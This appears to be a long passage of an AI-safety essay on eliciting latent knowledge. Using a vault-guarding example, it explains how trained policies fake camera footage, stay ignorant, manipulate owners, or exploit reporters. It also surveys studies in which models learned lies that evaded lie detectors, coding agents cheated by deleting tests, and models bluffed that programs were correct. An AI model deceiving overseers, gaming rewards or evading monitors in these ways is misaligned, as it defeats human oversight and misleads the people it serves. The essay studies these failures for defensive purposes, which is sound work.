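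The owners could use this by training the policy in many vaults with different wiring. How well it works depends on what happens when a blind routine goes wrong. Suppose the panel plays old footage in only one vault out of ten. If the panel does nothing in the other nine, always switching it on earns 0.95 in one vault and 0.8 in the rest, for an average of 0.815, which still beats leaving it off. If the panel blanks the screen in the other nine and the policy earns nothing there, the average is 0.095 and training eliminates the routine. A policy could also memorize one routine per vault, which requires recognizing the vault but not the theft. The owners would need a steady supply of new vaults in which wrong guesses earn little.

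### When the planner knows more than the predictor

In the original SmartVault, the forecasting loss preserves much of the predictor's knowledge, but the search may choose plans the predictor is wrong about. If the predictor wrongly expects a lock to hold, an honest reporter will repeat the mistake. Searching more plans makes it easier to find one that exploits such an error.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the agent's beliefs. They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in suitable environments once an agent is capable enough, provided it is in a position to guess correctly. In the vault, somebody is searching for plans that leave the predictor unable to guess correctly.

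A brute-force search scores a billion plans and keeps the best, without representing why that plan works. If the predictor is wrong about the plan, there may be no component whose knowledge could reveal the theft. But a learned planner may have chosen the plan using knowledge that the predictor lacks.

*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, extends this to plans that build another AI. The predictor can't predict what this child AI will do, because the child AI is smarter than it is. It can predict only that the footage will look exactly as it would have if nobody had done anything. The post compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but can predict that you will lose.

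The child might leave the diamond alone, or it might steal it and fake the camera feed. The forecast is the same either way, so working out which happens would not lower the predictor's loss, and an honest translation of its beliefs may not reveal the theft. But the predictor does have to know that the plan builds a powerful AI, because that is why the footage will look normal. Asking about the child could therefore expose the danger even if asking about the diamond does not.

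A commenter on the post asked how anyone came to build the child, and why an AI with a solution to ELK hadn't applied safety techniques to the child. These are fair questions, and the reporter should be able to answer them if the planner understands what it is building. But a reporter that can read only the predictor can't access what the planner knows.

The same commenter thought a separate planner was "obviously doomed" in the worst case, since it knows how and why it chose its actions and the predictor doesn't. Someone objected that the planner picks plans the reporter approves, so it is hard to see what would push it towards secretly bad ones. The commenter replied by asking where the plans come from. A planner that proposes several plans and carries out the one the reporter approves can still propose plans whose flaws only it understands. The objection would be stronger if the planner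 had no skill at exploiting the predictor, but rewarding approved plans is a way to train that skill.

The commenter's remedy was to put nearly all the knowledge in layers that prediction, planning and reporting share. The post's author accepted that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a design, and called the post "basically a hardness result" for cases where developers have no access to the planner.

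Sharing layers gives the reporter access to the planner's knowledge, but it also lets the reward change the layers that hold the predictor's knowledge. The forecasting loss then has to outweigh any reward the system could gain by forgetting. Suppose the system maximizes its average reward minus λ times its forecasting loss, where λ is a weight that the developers choose. In the panel example, the best policy that knows of thefts earns 0.80 once there is an honest reporter, and the ignorant one earns 0.95. If the system also has to forecast recorded robberies, half of them with tampering, the totals are:

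- With knowledge of tampering: 0.80 − 0.13λ
- Without it: 0.95 − 0.69λ

Training favors knowledge over ignorance if λ, the weight on the forecasting loss, is greater than about 0.27. If only one recorded robbery in a thousand involves tampering, λ has to be more than 50, and a system trained with that much weight on forecasting may be slow to learn to act. If the footage would look the same whatever happened to the diamond, no value of λ is large enough, because the forecasting loss doesn't depend on the diamond.

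Even a large λ protects knowledge only where the system makes forecasts. The network might have a feature that detects tampering in recorded robberies and still choose its own actions through a separate process that doesn't use it. This case doesn't meet ARC's last sign of knowledge, which requires the feature to make a difference on the input in question. Developers could reduce this risk by making the system forecast the results of its own actions, including facts they can check later by opening the vault.

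The commenter's other suggestion, feeding a separate planner's activations to the reporter, has a similar weakness. The planner learns from reward, so nothing prevents it from losing its knowledge of thefts when that knowledge no longer increases reward.

### Choosing not to find out

A policy may stay ignorant because knowing would lose it reward. Suppose a policy could check a pressure plate under the pedestal each night. It knows from experience that robbers take the diamond one night in five, and that the owners withhold the reward whenever it learns of a theft. So it plays old footage and never looks at the plate.

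On each of those nights, the policy's best guess is that the diamond is safe, with probability 0.8. "Safe" is therefore the honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition, and the policy earns 0.95 on average. If it looked at the plate, it would know about every theft and earn at most 0.8.

The owners can deal with this by asking the reporter for the probability of a theft. Suppose they reward the policy only if that probability is below 5%. A policy that doesn't look has to report 20% every night and earns nothing, while one that looks can report a much lower figure on four nights in five. Avoiding the plate therefore reduces the policy's reward instead of protecting it.

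This works because the policy still knows how often thefts happen. The one-parameter thief has no such belief, so the reporter has no 20% estimate to translate. Further training could also erase the pressure-plate policy's estimate. Once the owners start rewarding low probabilities, a policy that sincerely but wrongly believes thefts never happen would get more reward than one that knows they do. Training would then remove the knowledge without the policy deciding to forget it, and the policy would have nothing to report.

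A stricter rule would give reward only if the policy *knows* that the diamond is safe. Honest guarding would still earn 0.8, and the one-parameter thief would earn nothing, because it knows nothing about the diamond. This would remove most of the advantage of ignorance, but it requires more than ARC's guarantee provides. If someone asks a model whether it knows where the diamond is, a false "yes" breaks the guarantee only if the model knows that it doesn't know, and a simple policy may have no beliefs about its own knowledge. Narrow elicitation also deals with plain facts about the outside world, not with what the model itself has worked out.

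### A failure of ELK or of competence

If nobody and nothing in the system could have known about a theft, blaming the reporter seems wrong. Friedl and colleagues note that an agent can always be honest but may lack the information it needs to tell the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar limit: people's own AI can't protect them from a hostile AI if it doesn't know the attacker exists. Their plan relies on having an AI about as capable as its opponents, because ELK is supposed to make existing capability available to people and can't create more.

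The case is less clear when the developers' own reward caused the ignorance. In the panel example, training on footage alone favours a policy that knows about robberies and earns 0.99. Adding the reporter to the reward favours one that doesn't know about them and earns 0.95. ARC's requirement that the finished model do about as well on the original task hardly helps, since a drop of 0.04 could easily count as "about as well". The elicitation procedure still reports what the model knows, but the owners are worse informed than if they had used it only to ask questions.

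Developers could look for this by training a second policy on the same task without the reporter in its reward, then running the elicitation procedure on both. If the procedure finds knowledge of thefts only in the second policy, lack of capability is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The comparison would be rough, because the two policies may behave differently and so face different situations. It would also miss any knowledge that neither policy had an incentive to acquire.

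Experimenters already have to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge when they build models to test ELK methods on. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) trains models to withhold security flaws they have found in code, and requires that the models keep the ability to find them. Without that requirement, a model that had become worse at finding flaws would look the same as one that was hiding them. Developers who train against a reporter need a similar check on their policy, because a long run of "safe" answers could mean that the policy has stopped stealing or just that it no longer notices the theft.

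## Harms the reporter's questions do not reach

A policy can also do harm even if it keeps all its knowledge and the reporter is honest, as long as nobody asks about that harm. If the SmartVault's owners ask only about the diamond, they won't learn that the policy has started reading their mail, though they could find out by asking about the mail. Other harms are harder to ask about because people have no concept for them, and a reporter could meet ARC's standard for a solution without revealing any of these.

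### What narrow elicitation has to get right

Narrow elicitation covers questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. The Alignment Research Center called them "straightforward" when it announced its 2022 contest. Narrow elicitation leaves out ideas that the AI would first have to teach people, and disputes about definitions. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people can't ask about, and they don't mind if the AI attributes those events to chance.

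It matters why things look normal. Suppose somebody asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may think in terms of constantly changing physical fields, with no chairs among them. The reporter should still answer yes if nobody has touched the chair, because being the same chair is the person's explanation for why it looks the same. If a thief has swapped it for a replica, it looks the same because the thief picked a good match, so the reporter must not say that nothing has happened to it. That answer would be false even if the thief had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same chair.

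The standard for the reporter's answers is looser when people had no real explanation to begin with. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he picks 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's answer, since nobody expects a better reason for a 7. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's brain produces "Paris", the reporter can't answer that he learned it in school, because people do have that explanation for the answer and in this case it is wrong.

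The explanation doesn't have to be good science. If people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should ideally answer that miasma was present, because the word roughly refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should answer that miasma wasn't the cause. But the concept is so vague that Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a compelling failure of ELK.

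### An advertisement and its effects five years later

Much of what changes a person's values is more like Bob's 7 than his "Paris". For example, people seldom know why one conversation stayed with them and another didn't.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. Nobody kidnapped her or faked any footage, and if she looks back over those five years, she finds nothing wrong. A solution to ELK would let her distinguish a world where people are safe from one where they are dead and only look happy on camera, but not noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

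The case is a particular problem for the reward ARC hoped to build from ELK, because that reward relies on future people to judge how well things turned out, so the viewer's enthusiasm would count in favour of the paperclips.

With a more ambitious kind of ELK, she could learn whether something she would disapprove of had influenced her decision. Christiano and colleagues think the approaches in their report probably couldn't be extended to do this, so they look for a way around the problem.

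Ordinary questions might still uncover some manipulation. If the marketer held a meeting about turning viewers into paperclip makers, the meeting is a plain fact, and an AI that knew about it would have to answer honestly. But manipulation doesn't require a plan. A policy that picks advertisements for reward could settle on this advertisement by trial and error, much as the one-parameter thief settled on playing old footage, and then there would be no intention to report.

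### Why optimization makes the gap matter

Suppose the SmartVault's search finds 1,000 plans with excellent predicted footage. Of these, 900 steal the diamond in ways that a question to the reporter would expose, and 90 guard it honestly. The other 10 leave the diamond alone but manipulate the owners. They use the timing of alerts and the wording of daily summaries to make the owners fonder of the vault and, years later, willing to sign the diamond over to the vault's manufacturer.

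If the owners picked one of the 1,000 plans at random, they would lose the diamond 91% of the time. An honest reporter lets them discard the 900 thefts, which cuts the risk to 10% but also raises the share of manipulative plans among the options from 1% to 10%.

But a search picks the plan that scores best, not one at random. If the search is rewarded for owners' ratings, and owners who have grown fond of the vault rate it higher, the 10 manipulative plans will score highest and the search will choose one of them. Asking more questions about the diamond wouldn't help, because for years the honest answer would be that it is on its pedestal.

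Optimization can also exploit borderline cases. ARC's honesty test forbids only answers that the model unambiguously knows to be worse than another. One training procedure that Christiano and colleagues suggest likewise penalizes an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative. Where no answer is clearly worse, the reporter may answer either way. If it tends to answer "safe" in some of those cases, optimization will favour plans that lead to them.

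Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon over many years. They don't treat this as a central example of robbery, and it's hard to see why anyone would do it. Borderline cases involving people are more worrying. If a mild sedative in the water makes everyone placid, "are they happy?" may have no clear answer. If placid people are easier to look after than happy ones and the reporter answers "yes" for both, training rewards using the sedative.

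Christiano and colleagues advise researchers to ignore borderline cases and look for unambiguous failures. This is sensible in the builder-breaker game, where a disputed counterexample proves little, but a policy in training gets its reward whether or not the answer is disputed.

### Mundane questions and their limits

The main defence of narrow elicitation is that people don't need correct answers in ambiguous cases if they can avoid those cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy. An AI that keeps people out of such situations leaves them free to grow wiser and decide the hard questions later.

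People can check whether a situation has become strange by asking how it came about. Suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The new strawberry has no such history. The reporter could at best answer that the atoms came together by chance or that something happened beyond human understanding, and either answer would warn people that the situation is strange.

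This deals with the borderline cases fairly well. "Has anyone removed carbon from the diamond?" and "Did anyone put something in the water?" have clear answers, even if "Is it still my diamond?" doesn't. The owners could reject any plan with a strange history, but they would have to give up some good things too, such as a medicine that works for reasons nobody can follow.

The advertisement would still get through. The viewer watched it, talked to her friends and changed her mind over five years, which is how people normally change their minds, so asking about the history of her opinions turns up nothing strange.

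Christiano and colleagues also assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence on their behalf, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. If keeping people safe turned out to be hard, the AI would have more reward to gain by only appearing to do so.

Even then, each day's choices shape the person who makes the next day's, and small errors could add up. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI. That is true, but ordinary errors partly cancel, and errors that serve somebody's purpose may not. Suppose each day can move a person 0.1% of the way from her present values to a devotion to paperclips without her noticing. If the direction is random each day, after ten years she will typically be about 6% of that distance from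 where she started. If something pushes her toward paperclips every day, she gets there in 1,000 days.

### Averaging over the other advertisements

Since questions can't identify the manipulation, Christiano and colleagues try to make it harmless by using the fact that it is rare, because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully. Before the viewer sees any advertisement, she might see any one of many, and she doesn't much care which. Nearly all her possible future selves would think the paperclip future was bad, and only the one who watched this particular advertisement would like it.

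The AI could judge a future by the average verdict of all the future selves whose lives look equally good to the user now. If she might see any one of 1,000 advertisements, and only one would turn her into a paperclip enthusiast, the paperclip future gets 0.1% approval. She doesn't have to know how the manipulation works, or that there was any.

The idea is clever because the careful selection that makes manipulation effective also makes it unusual. But the marketer could offer a free lunch with the advertisement. The viewer would then prefer the future in which she watches it, so that future would no longer be one of many that look equally good. She could treat nearly equal futures as equal, but she would then miss some free lunches. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues allow for trusting a range of future people instead of a single favourite when the favourite is unusually likely to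 choose badly.

The average also depends on where the futures come from. If the AI has already searched for plans that people will later approve of, manipulation may appear in 600 of the 1,000 futures it considers, and the paperclips would then get 60% approval. To avoid this, the futures would have to come from a process that hasn't selected for approval.

Averaging can also reject something good because it is rare. Christiano and colleagues suppose that air slightly different from what people are used to drives them mad, but too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI considers ten mixtures of gases and only the normal one keeps people sane, nine out of ten future selves are mad, and their verdicts outweigh the sane one's in the average.

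They propose trusting the average unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They reject trusting whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include other people's manipulation. This seems workable for the air. It is less clear how to treat a rare book that changes someone's mind for good reasons, since its rarity and novelty don't distinguish it from the advertisement.

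### Asking someone else to judge

An AI working for the viewer might find it easier to manipulate her than to serve her. Christiano and colleagues want AI systems to gather resources that people can use later, which may involve making money in a competitive economy. Persuading the owners to be happy with an empty bank account could be much easier than making that money.

The proposed answer is decoupling, which means that the person who evaluates a future should not live in it. She learns about it by asking the present AI what it predicts would happen there. Making the people in that future easy to please therefore doesn't raise its score.

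Suppose that in one future the AI has made the owners rich, and they rate their lives 0.7. In the other it has made them content to have nothing, and they rate their lives 1.0. If the owners in each future rate their own, the poor future scores higher. If the rich owners rate the poor future instead, they might give it 0.1.

But someone also has to judge the rich future. If the poor owners do it, and the AI has taught them that money is worthless, they might give the rich future 0, and the poor future wins again, by 0.1 to 0. Manipulation can still lower a rival future's score under decoupling, even though it can't raise a future's own.

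A single judge from a third future would avoid this, provided nobody had manipulated her either. That condition is hard to meet with a trained policy, because the same policy acts in every future under consideration. If it has learned to flatter whoever it deals with, it will have flattered the judge too. Averaging has the same weakness, because an influence present in every future doesn't average out.

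Christiano and colleagues note the further complication that the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the future she is judging. They think the basic idea can probably work, and averaging is their current best guess about how to deal with subtle manipulation.

### Futures that won't happen

Both ideas require the AI to answer questions about how things could have gone. This is relatively easy when the AI is searching over its own possible actions, since it already predicts the result of each one. Christiano and colleagues expect it to be much harder when other agents, whether adversaries or future copies of the AI, are also weighing their options.

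For example, an AI that understands the marketer well may predict with 99% confidence that she will choose the manipulative advertisement. If it weights the possible futures by how likely they are, the paperclip enthusiast gets 99% of the weight. To reduce the enthusiast's influence, the AI has to give extra weight to advertisements it predicts the marketer won't choose, and its forecasts don't determine how much weight each should get.

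A less capable AI might know only that some adversary exists and be unable to work out which options the adversary considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the rough reasoning such an AI uses to predict the adversary's effects would also let it estimate what might have happened otherwise. They consider this plausible but far from certain. They write that counterfactuals could fairly plausibly remain an open problem for this kind of reward even if narrow ELK is solved.

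The ELK guarantee covers only what the model knows, so it may cover less for a single network trained by reward than for a search. The network can choose an advertisement without considering the other 999, and it may then have no knowledge of how the viewer would have turned out after watching any of those.

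## Reporters with small error rates under heavy optimization

Even if the owners ask every question that matters, they depend on the reporter never giving an answer that contradicts the model's latent knowledge. A reporter that survived ARC's game could still make a few rare errors. An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for most purposes, but optimization can make those errors far more common.

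The error rate *e* is the share of ordinary behaviour that the model knows is unsafe but the reporter calls "safe". This is smaller than the share of thefts that the reporter misses. If one ordinary plan in a thousand is a theft, and the reporter misses one theft in a thousand, then *e* is one in a million.

### Picking the best of many plans

Suppose the SmartVault's search draws *n* ordinary plans at random and carries out the one with the highest reward. Suppose also that a theft the reporter misses earns more than any honest plan, perhaps because the reward subtracts the cost of electricity and an empty vault is cheap to run. The search then picks an error whenever its sample contains one. Each plan has a probability of 1 − *e* of not being an error, so the chance that the best of *n* is an error is

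1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a million, this is about 0.1% for a thousand plans and 63% for a million.

Testing the reporter first gives limited reassurance unless the tests far outnumber the plans to be searched. The chance that *n* random tests turn up no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is also the chance that a search over *n* plans is safe. A reporter with three errors per million has a 5% chance of passing a million tests, and even if it passes, a search over a million plans has a 95% chance of failing. To be 95% confident that such a search carries no more than a 1% risk, the owners would need about 300 million tests without an error. Someone would also have to know the right answer to each test, but the owners wanted ELK because they often don't know the right answers.

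Searching through more plans usually improves the outcome at first, then makes it worse. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans protect the diamond and score 1.0, one in a million fails without the reporter detecting it and scores 1.1, and the rest visibly fail and score 0.

| Plans searched | Chance of keeping the diamond | Chance of a theft the reporter misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
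| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The owners do best if they stop searching after about 900 plans. But the reward of the chosen plan never falls as the search goes on, so they can't see when to stop. Stopping at the best point also helps less when the job is harder. If only one plan in 100,000 guards the diamond properly, the best point is around 240,000 plans, where the owners have a 72% chance of keeping the diamond and a 21% chance of losing it to an undetected theft.

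These results depend heavily on the errors earning more than honest success. If the good plans also earned 1.1 and the search broke ties at random, the chance of picking an error would be at most *e*/(*e* + *g*) however long the search ran, where *g* is the share of good plans. With *g* at 1%, that is one in 10,000. Developers who know how well an honest plan can do could therefore cap the reward at that level. The cap would help little on a task so hard that honest success is as rare as the reporter's errors, because the search would then pick an error half the time.

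### How far training can raise the error rate

A search over a fixed pool can only pick plans already in the pool, and it doesn't change how common each kind of plan is there. Training by reward does change how often the policy produces each kind of plan, so its risk depends on how far the policy has moved from where it started.

The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output of the trained policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the original, or reference, policy, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence *K* is the average of this number over the trained policy's outputs, in nats. At 1 nat, a typical output is about 2.7 times as likely as before, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times as likely.

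Let *p* be the trained policy's error rate. Looking only at whether each output is an error, and ignoring everything else about it, can't increase the divergence, so

*K* ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*e*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *e*)).

The right-hand side equals *p* ln(1/*e*), plus a term that is never negative, minus the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. That uncertainty is at most ln 2, the value for a fair coin. Therefore *K* ≥ *p* ln(1/*e*) − ln 2, which rearranges to

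*p* ≤ (*K* + ln 2) / ln(1/*e*).

| Original error rate | Most errors at 1 nat | At 5 nats | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 25% | 82% | No limit |
| One in a million | 12% | 41% | 77% |
| One in a billion | 8% | 27% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 6% | 21% | 39% |

These are upper bounds, and a trained policy may make no errors, for instance if the reward doesn't favour them. The formula is also loose when the policy has barely changed. At 0 nats the policy is identical to the reference policy, but the formula still allows a 5% error rate for a reporter that errs once in a million. Solving the first inequality numerically gives 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats. A policy can reach those figures by sampling from the reference policy's errors with probability *p* and from its other outputs otherwise.

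The bound falls very slowly as the reporter improves, because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Cutting the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the bound at 1 nat only from 12% to 8%. To keep errors below 1% at 1 nat, even by the tighter calculation, the original error rate would have to be about one in 10⁴⁶. No test could establish an error rate that low, so it would have to be proved.

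Picking the best of *n* outputs shows how pessimistic the bound can be. If the reference policy's outputs are ranked by reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with no ties, an output at rank *u* becomes *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be chosen. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs gives a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For a thousand plans, the divergence is 5.9 nats and the bound allows an error rate of 48%, while the true rate is 0.1%. For a million plans, it is 12.8 nats, and the bound of 98% is much closer to the true rate of 63%. The bound is loose for a small search because most of the divergence comes from dropping mediocre plans, while the bound also covers a policy that has moved straight towards the errors.

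Divergence adds up over long outputs. A language model that diverges by only 0.01 nats per token (a short piece of text) diverges by 10 nats over a thousand tokens. So a small change at each token can allow a large change in how often a whole plan fools the reporter.

Developers often limit the movement by reducing the reward by β times the divergence, where β is a weight they choose. The best policy under this rule is the original one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. If errors earn 1 more than everything else, the odds of an error grow by a factor of exp(1/β). With an original error rate of one in a million, the final rate is 0.015% at a weight of 0.2, 2% at 0.1, and 99.8% at 0.05. Halving a penalty that looks strong enough can therefore make it useless, and developers who don't know the original error rate can't tell whether their penalty is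 strong enough.

### When a proxy turns against its purpose

The vault search that helps up to 900 plans and then hurts is an example of Goodhart's law. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how common that pattern is in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They built small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxy rewards by blending the true reward with another random one in varying proportions. They then optimized each proxy harder and harder and recorded the true reward.

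The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. In the others it typically kept rising, so optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always become harmful. But this share is weak evidence about a reporter, because these proxies were usually somewhat wrong in many places, while a good reporter would be right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The descriptions of all possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line through it. Optimization moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, this also increases the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction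 may reduce the true reward. Each later face adds another risk of this, and the proxy improves more slowly after each turn.

That slowdown provides a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy. Beyond that point, some true reward consistent with θ would be falling. The rule prevented the harmful drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Often the true reward would have kept rising, but the rule stopped training because a fall was possible.

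The owners of the vault would have trouble using the stopping rule, because they can't work out θ from the reporter's error rate. The error rate weights each mistake by how often it comes up in ordinary behaviour. θ is the angle between the two rewards across all states and actions, including ones that ordinary policies almost never reach. A reporter could err on one ordinary plan in a million and still define a reward at a wide angle to the true one. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the owners guess too small an angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

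### Lie detectors in the training signal

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI ran an experiment similar to the vault with language models. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one conversation, a finance chief asks an app's AI whether there have been problems with its recommendations. The AI's notes record that it showed unsuitable content to children. In the truthful reply the AI admits this, and in the deceptive reply it says all is well.

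They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Simulated labellers judged the remaining examples. These labellers preferred a convincing lie to the truth, but sent any reply the detector flagged to a more careful reviewer. A truthful reply scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The highest-scoring policy tells only lies that the detector misses, so training could produce an honest model only if it failed to find that policy.

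They compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so the model never generates its own replies during training.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught before training | Lies among the trained model's replies |
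|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive replies fell abruptly once the detector caught about 70% to 75% of lies. Below that range, more than 85% of replies were deceptive. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse but stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

The rewards imply that training selected for lies the detector misses, and didn't just make the GRPO model lie more. If the detector had still caught 57% of the model's lies, lying would have earned 0.43 × 2 − 0.57, or 0.29 on average, compared with 1 for the truth, and a model that lied 93% of the time would have done poorly. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the deceptive policies evaded the detector used in training with very high probability.

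The weight on staying close to the original model, β, mattered most when the detector was weak. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased β, because the original model was already fairly honest. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the replies were undetected lies, and the replies became more degenerate as β fell. Changing β had much less effect with a detector that caught about 91% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a β high enough to keep deception low would be practical for frontier models, whose developers have been using lower and lower values.

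Even the 95% detector missed one lie in twenty. By the best-of-*n* formula, that error rate would make failure nearly certain after a hundred tries, yet the model trained with the detector was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave suggest that, with their more accurate detectors, the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn that such lies were rewarded. If so, the model stayed honest because of a flaw in the learned reward, and a better reward model might not have that flaw. Cundy and Gleave found that a more powerful reward model, trained on the true reward values, generally led to more deception at the same detector accuracy. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn the pattern, although larger models make better detectors possible too.

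The 8% figure is uncertain because another language model judged which replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Some of the replies it counted as lies may not have been deceptive.

### Training signals from inside the model

More recent experiments have mostly given the detector a more direct role in training, and several report gains in honesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, whose experiments on frozen and updated probes were described earlier, also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against dishonesty probes that were updated during training. It measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The original model was honest on 47% of 100 prompts. Training with a single linear probe raised this to 63%, and training with several at once raised it to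 75%, without making the model less useful. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, while the retrained model disputed the premise.

The share of honest answers reported for each probe comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on MASK while keeping at least 95% of the original usefulness. Choosing the best of a few checkpoints probably makes these figures slightly too high. Even in the best case, a quarter of the answers were dishonest. Newly fitted probes could still separate honest from dishonest text almost perfectly afterwards, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, so the information a reporter would need remained available.

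*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested training that passes gradients through a harmfulness probe, using the probe to work out how each activation should change. The original probe's AUC dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was refitted along the way. A new linear probe recovered an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. Training with a reward computed on a frozen copy of the base model also rotated the internal representation, by about 50 degrees in Mistral, but the original probe stayed accurate.

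In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the frozen copy when training Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. During reinforcement learning, one set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections using the unchanged base model's activations on that text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how it represented a claim.

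The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims overall.

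Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to pick the best of up to 256 corrections, and quality kept improving throughout that range. This is encouraging for everyday use but weak evidence about rare errors. If the probe badly overrated one correction in a thousand, a sample of 256 would include such a correction only 23% of the time. The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but say this could plausibly change with further optimization. Developers have a financial reason to optimize further anyway, since Prasad and colleagues estimate that the computation for 300 training steps costs about $3,800 with probes and $344,000 with Gemini as the grader.

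Coding agents are a harder test because many of them cheat to begin with, for example by deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer into their code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, labelled them for cheating, and trained a detector on the model's internal states as it writes. Using the detector as a strong penalty in GRPO reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed.

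The same work shows how much a detector's accuracy depends on what its labels mean. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognize only cheating that succeeded, labeling failed attempts as innocent. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, these detectors had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.99 for successful cheating, but between 0.13 and 0.65 for cheating attempts in general, which at the low end is much worse than guessing. Anyone who saw only the high scores could badly underestimate how often such a detector would pass an agent that was trying to cheat.

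### Dishonesty without a detector in the reward

A model can also learn to give convenient answers when nobody is checking for lies. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check, since no finite set of tests can prove a program correct. The model therefore always earns *b* for falsely calling a buggy program correct.

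If the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p* and earns a reward *r* when it does, trying honestly earns *pr* on average. Bluffing earns *b*, so honesty should survive when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. For a coding model that succeeds 73.5% of the time, the reward for a proven bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproven "correct". In seven settings, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run that started above this threshold ended with honesty collapsed.

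Runs slightly below the threshold could recover, because practice made the model better at proving its claims. When the experimenters instead rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start, practice didn't increase the reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed. Rewarding honesty too much also did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. One model stayed at least 67% honest when the reward for honesty started high and was later cut to a ratio at which the same model, trained from the start, fell to between 4% and 15%.

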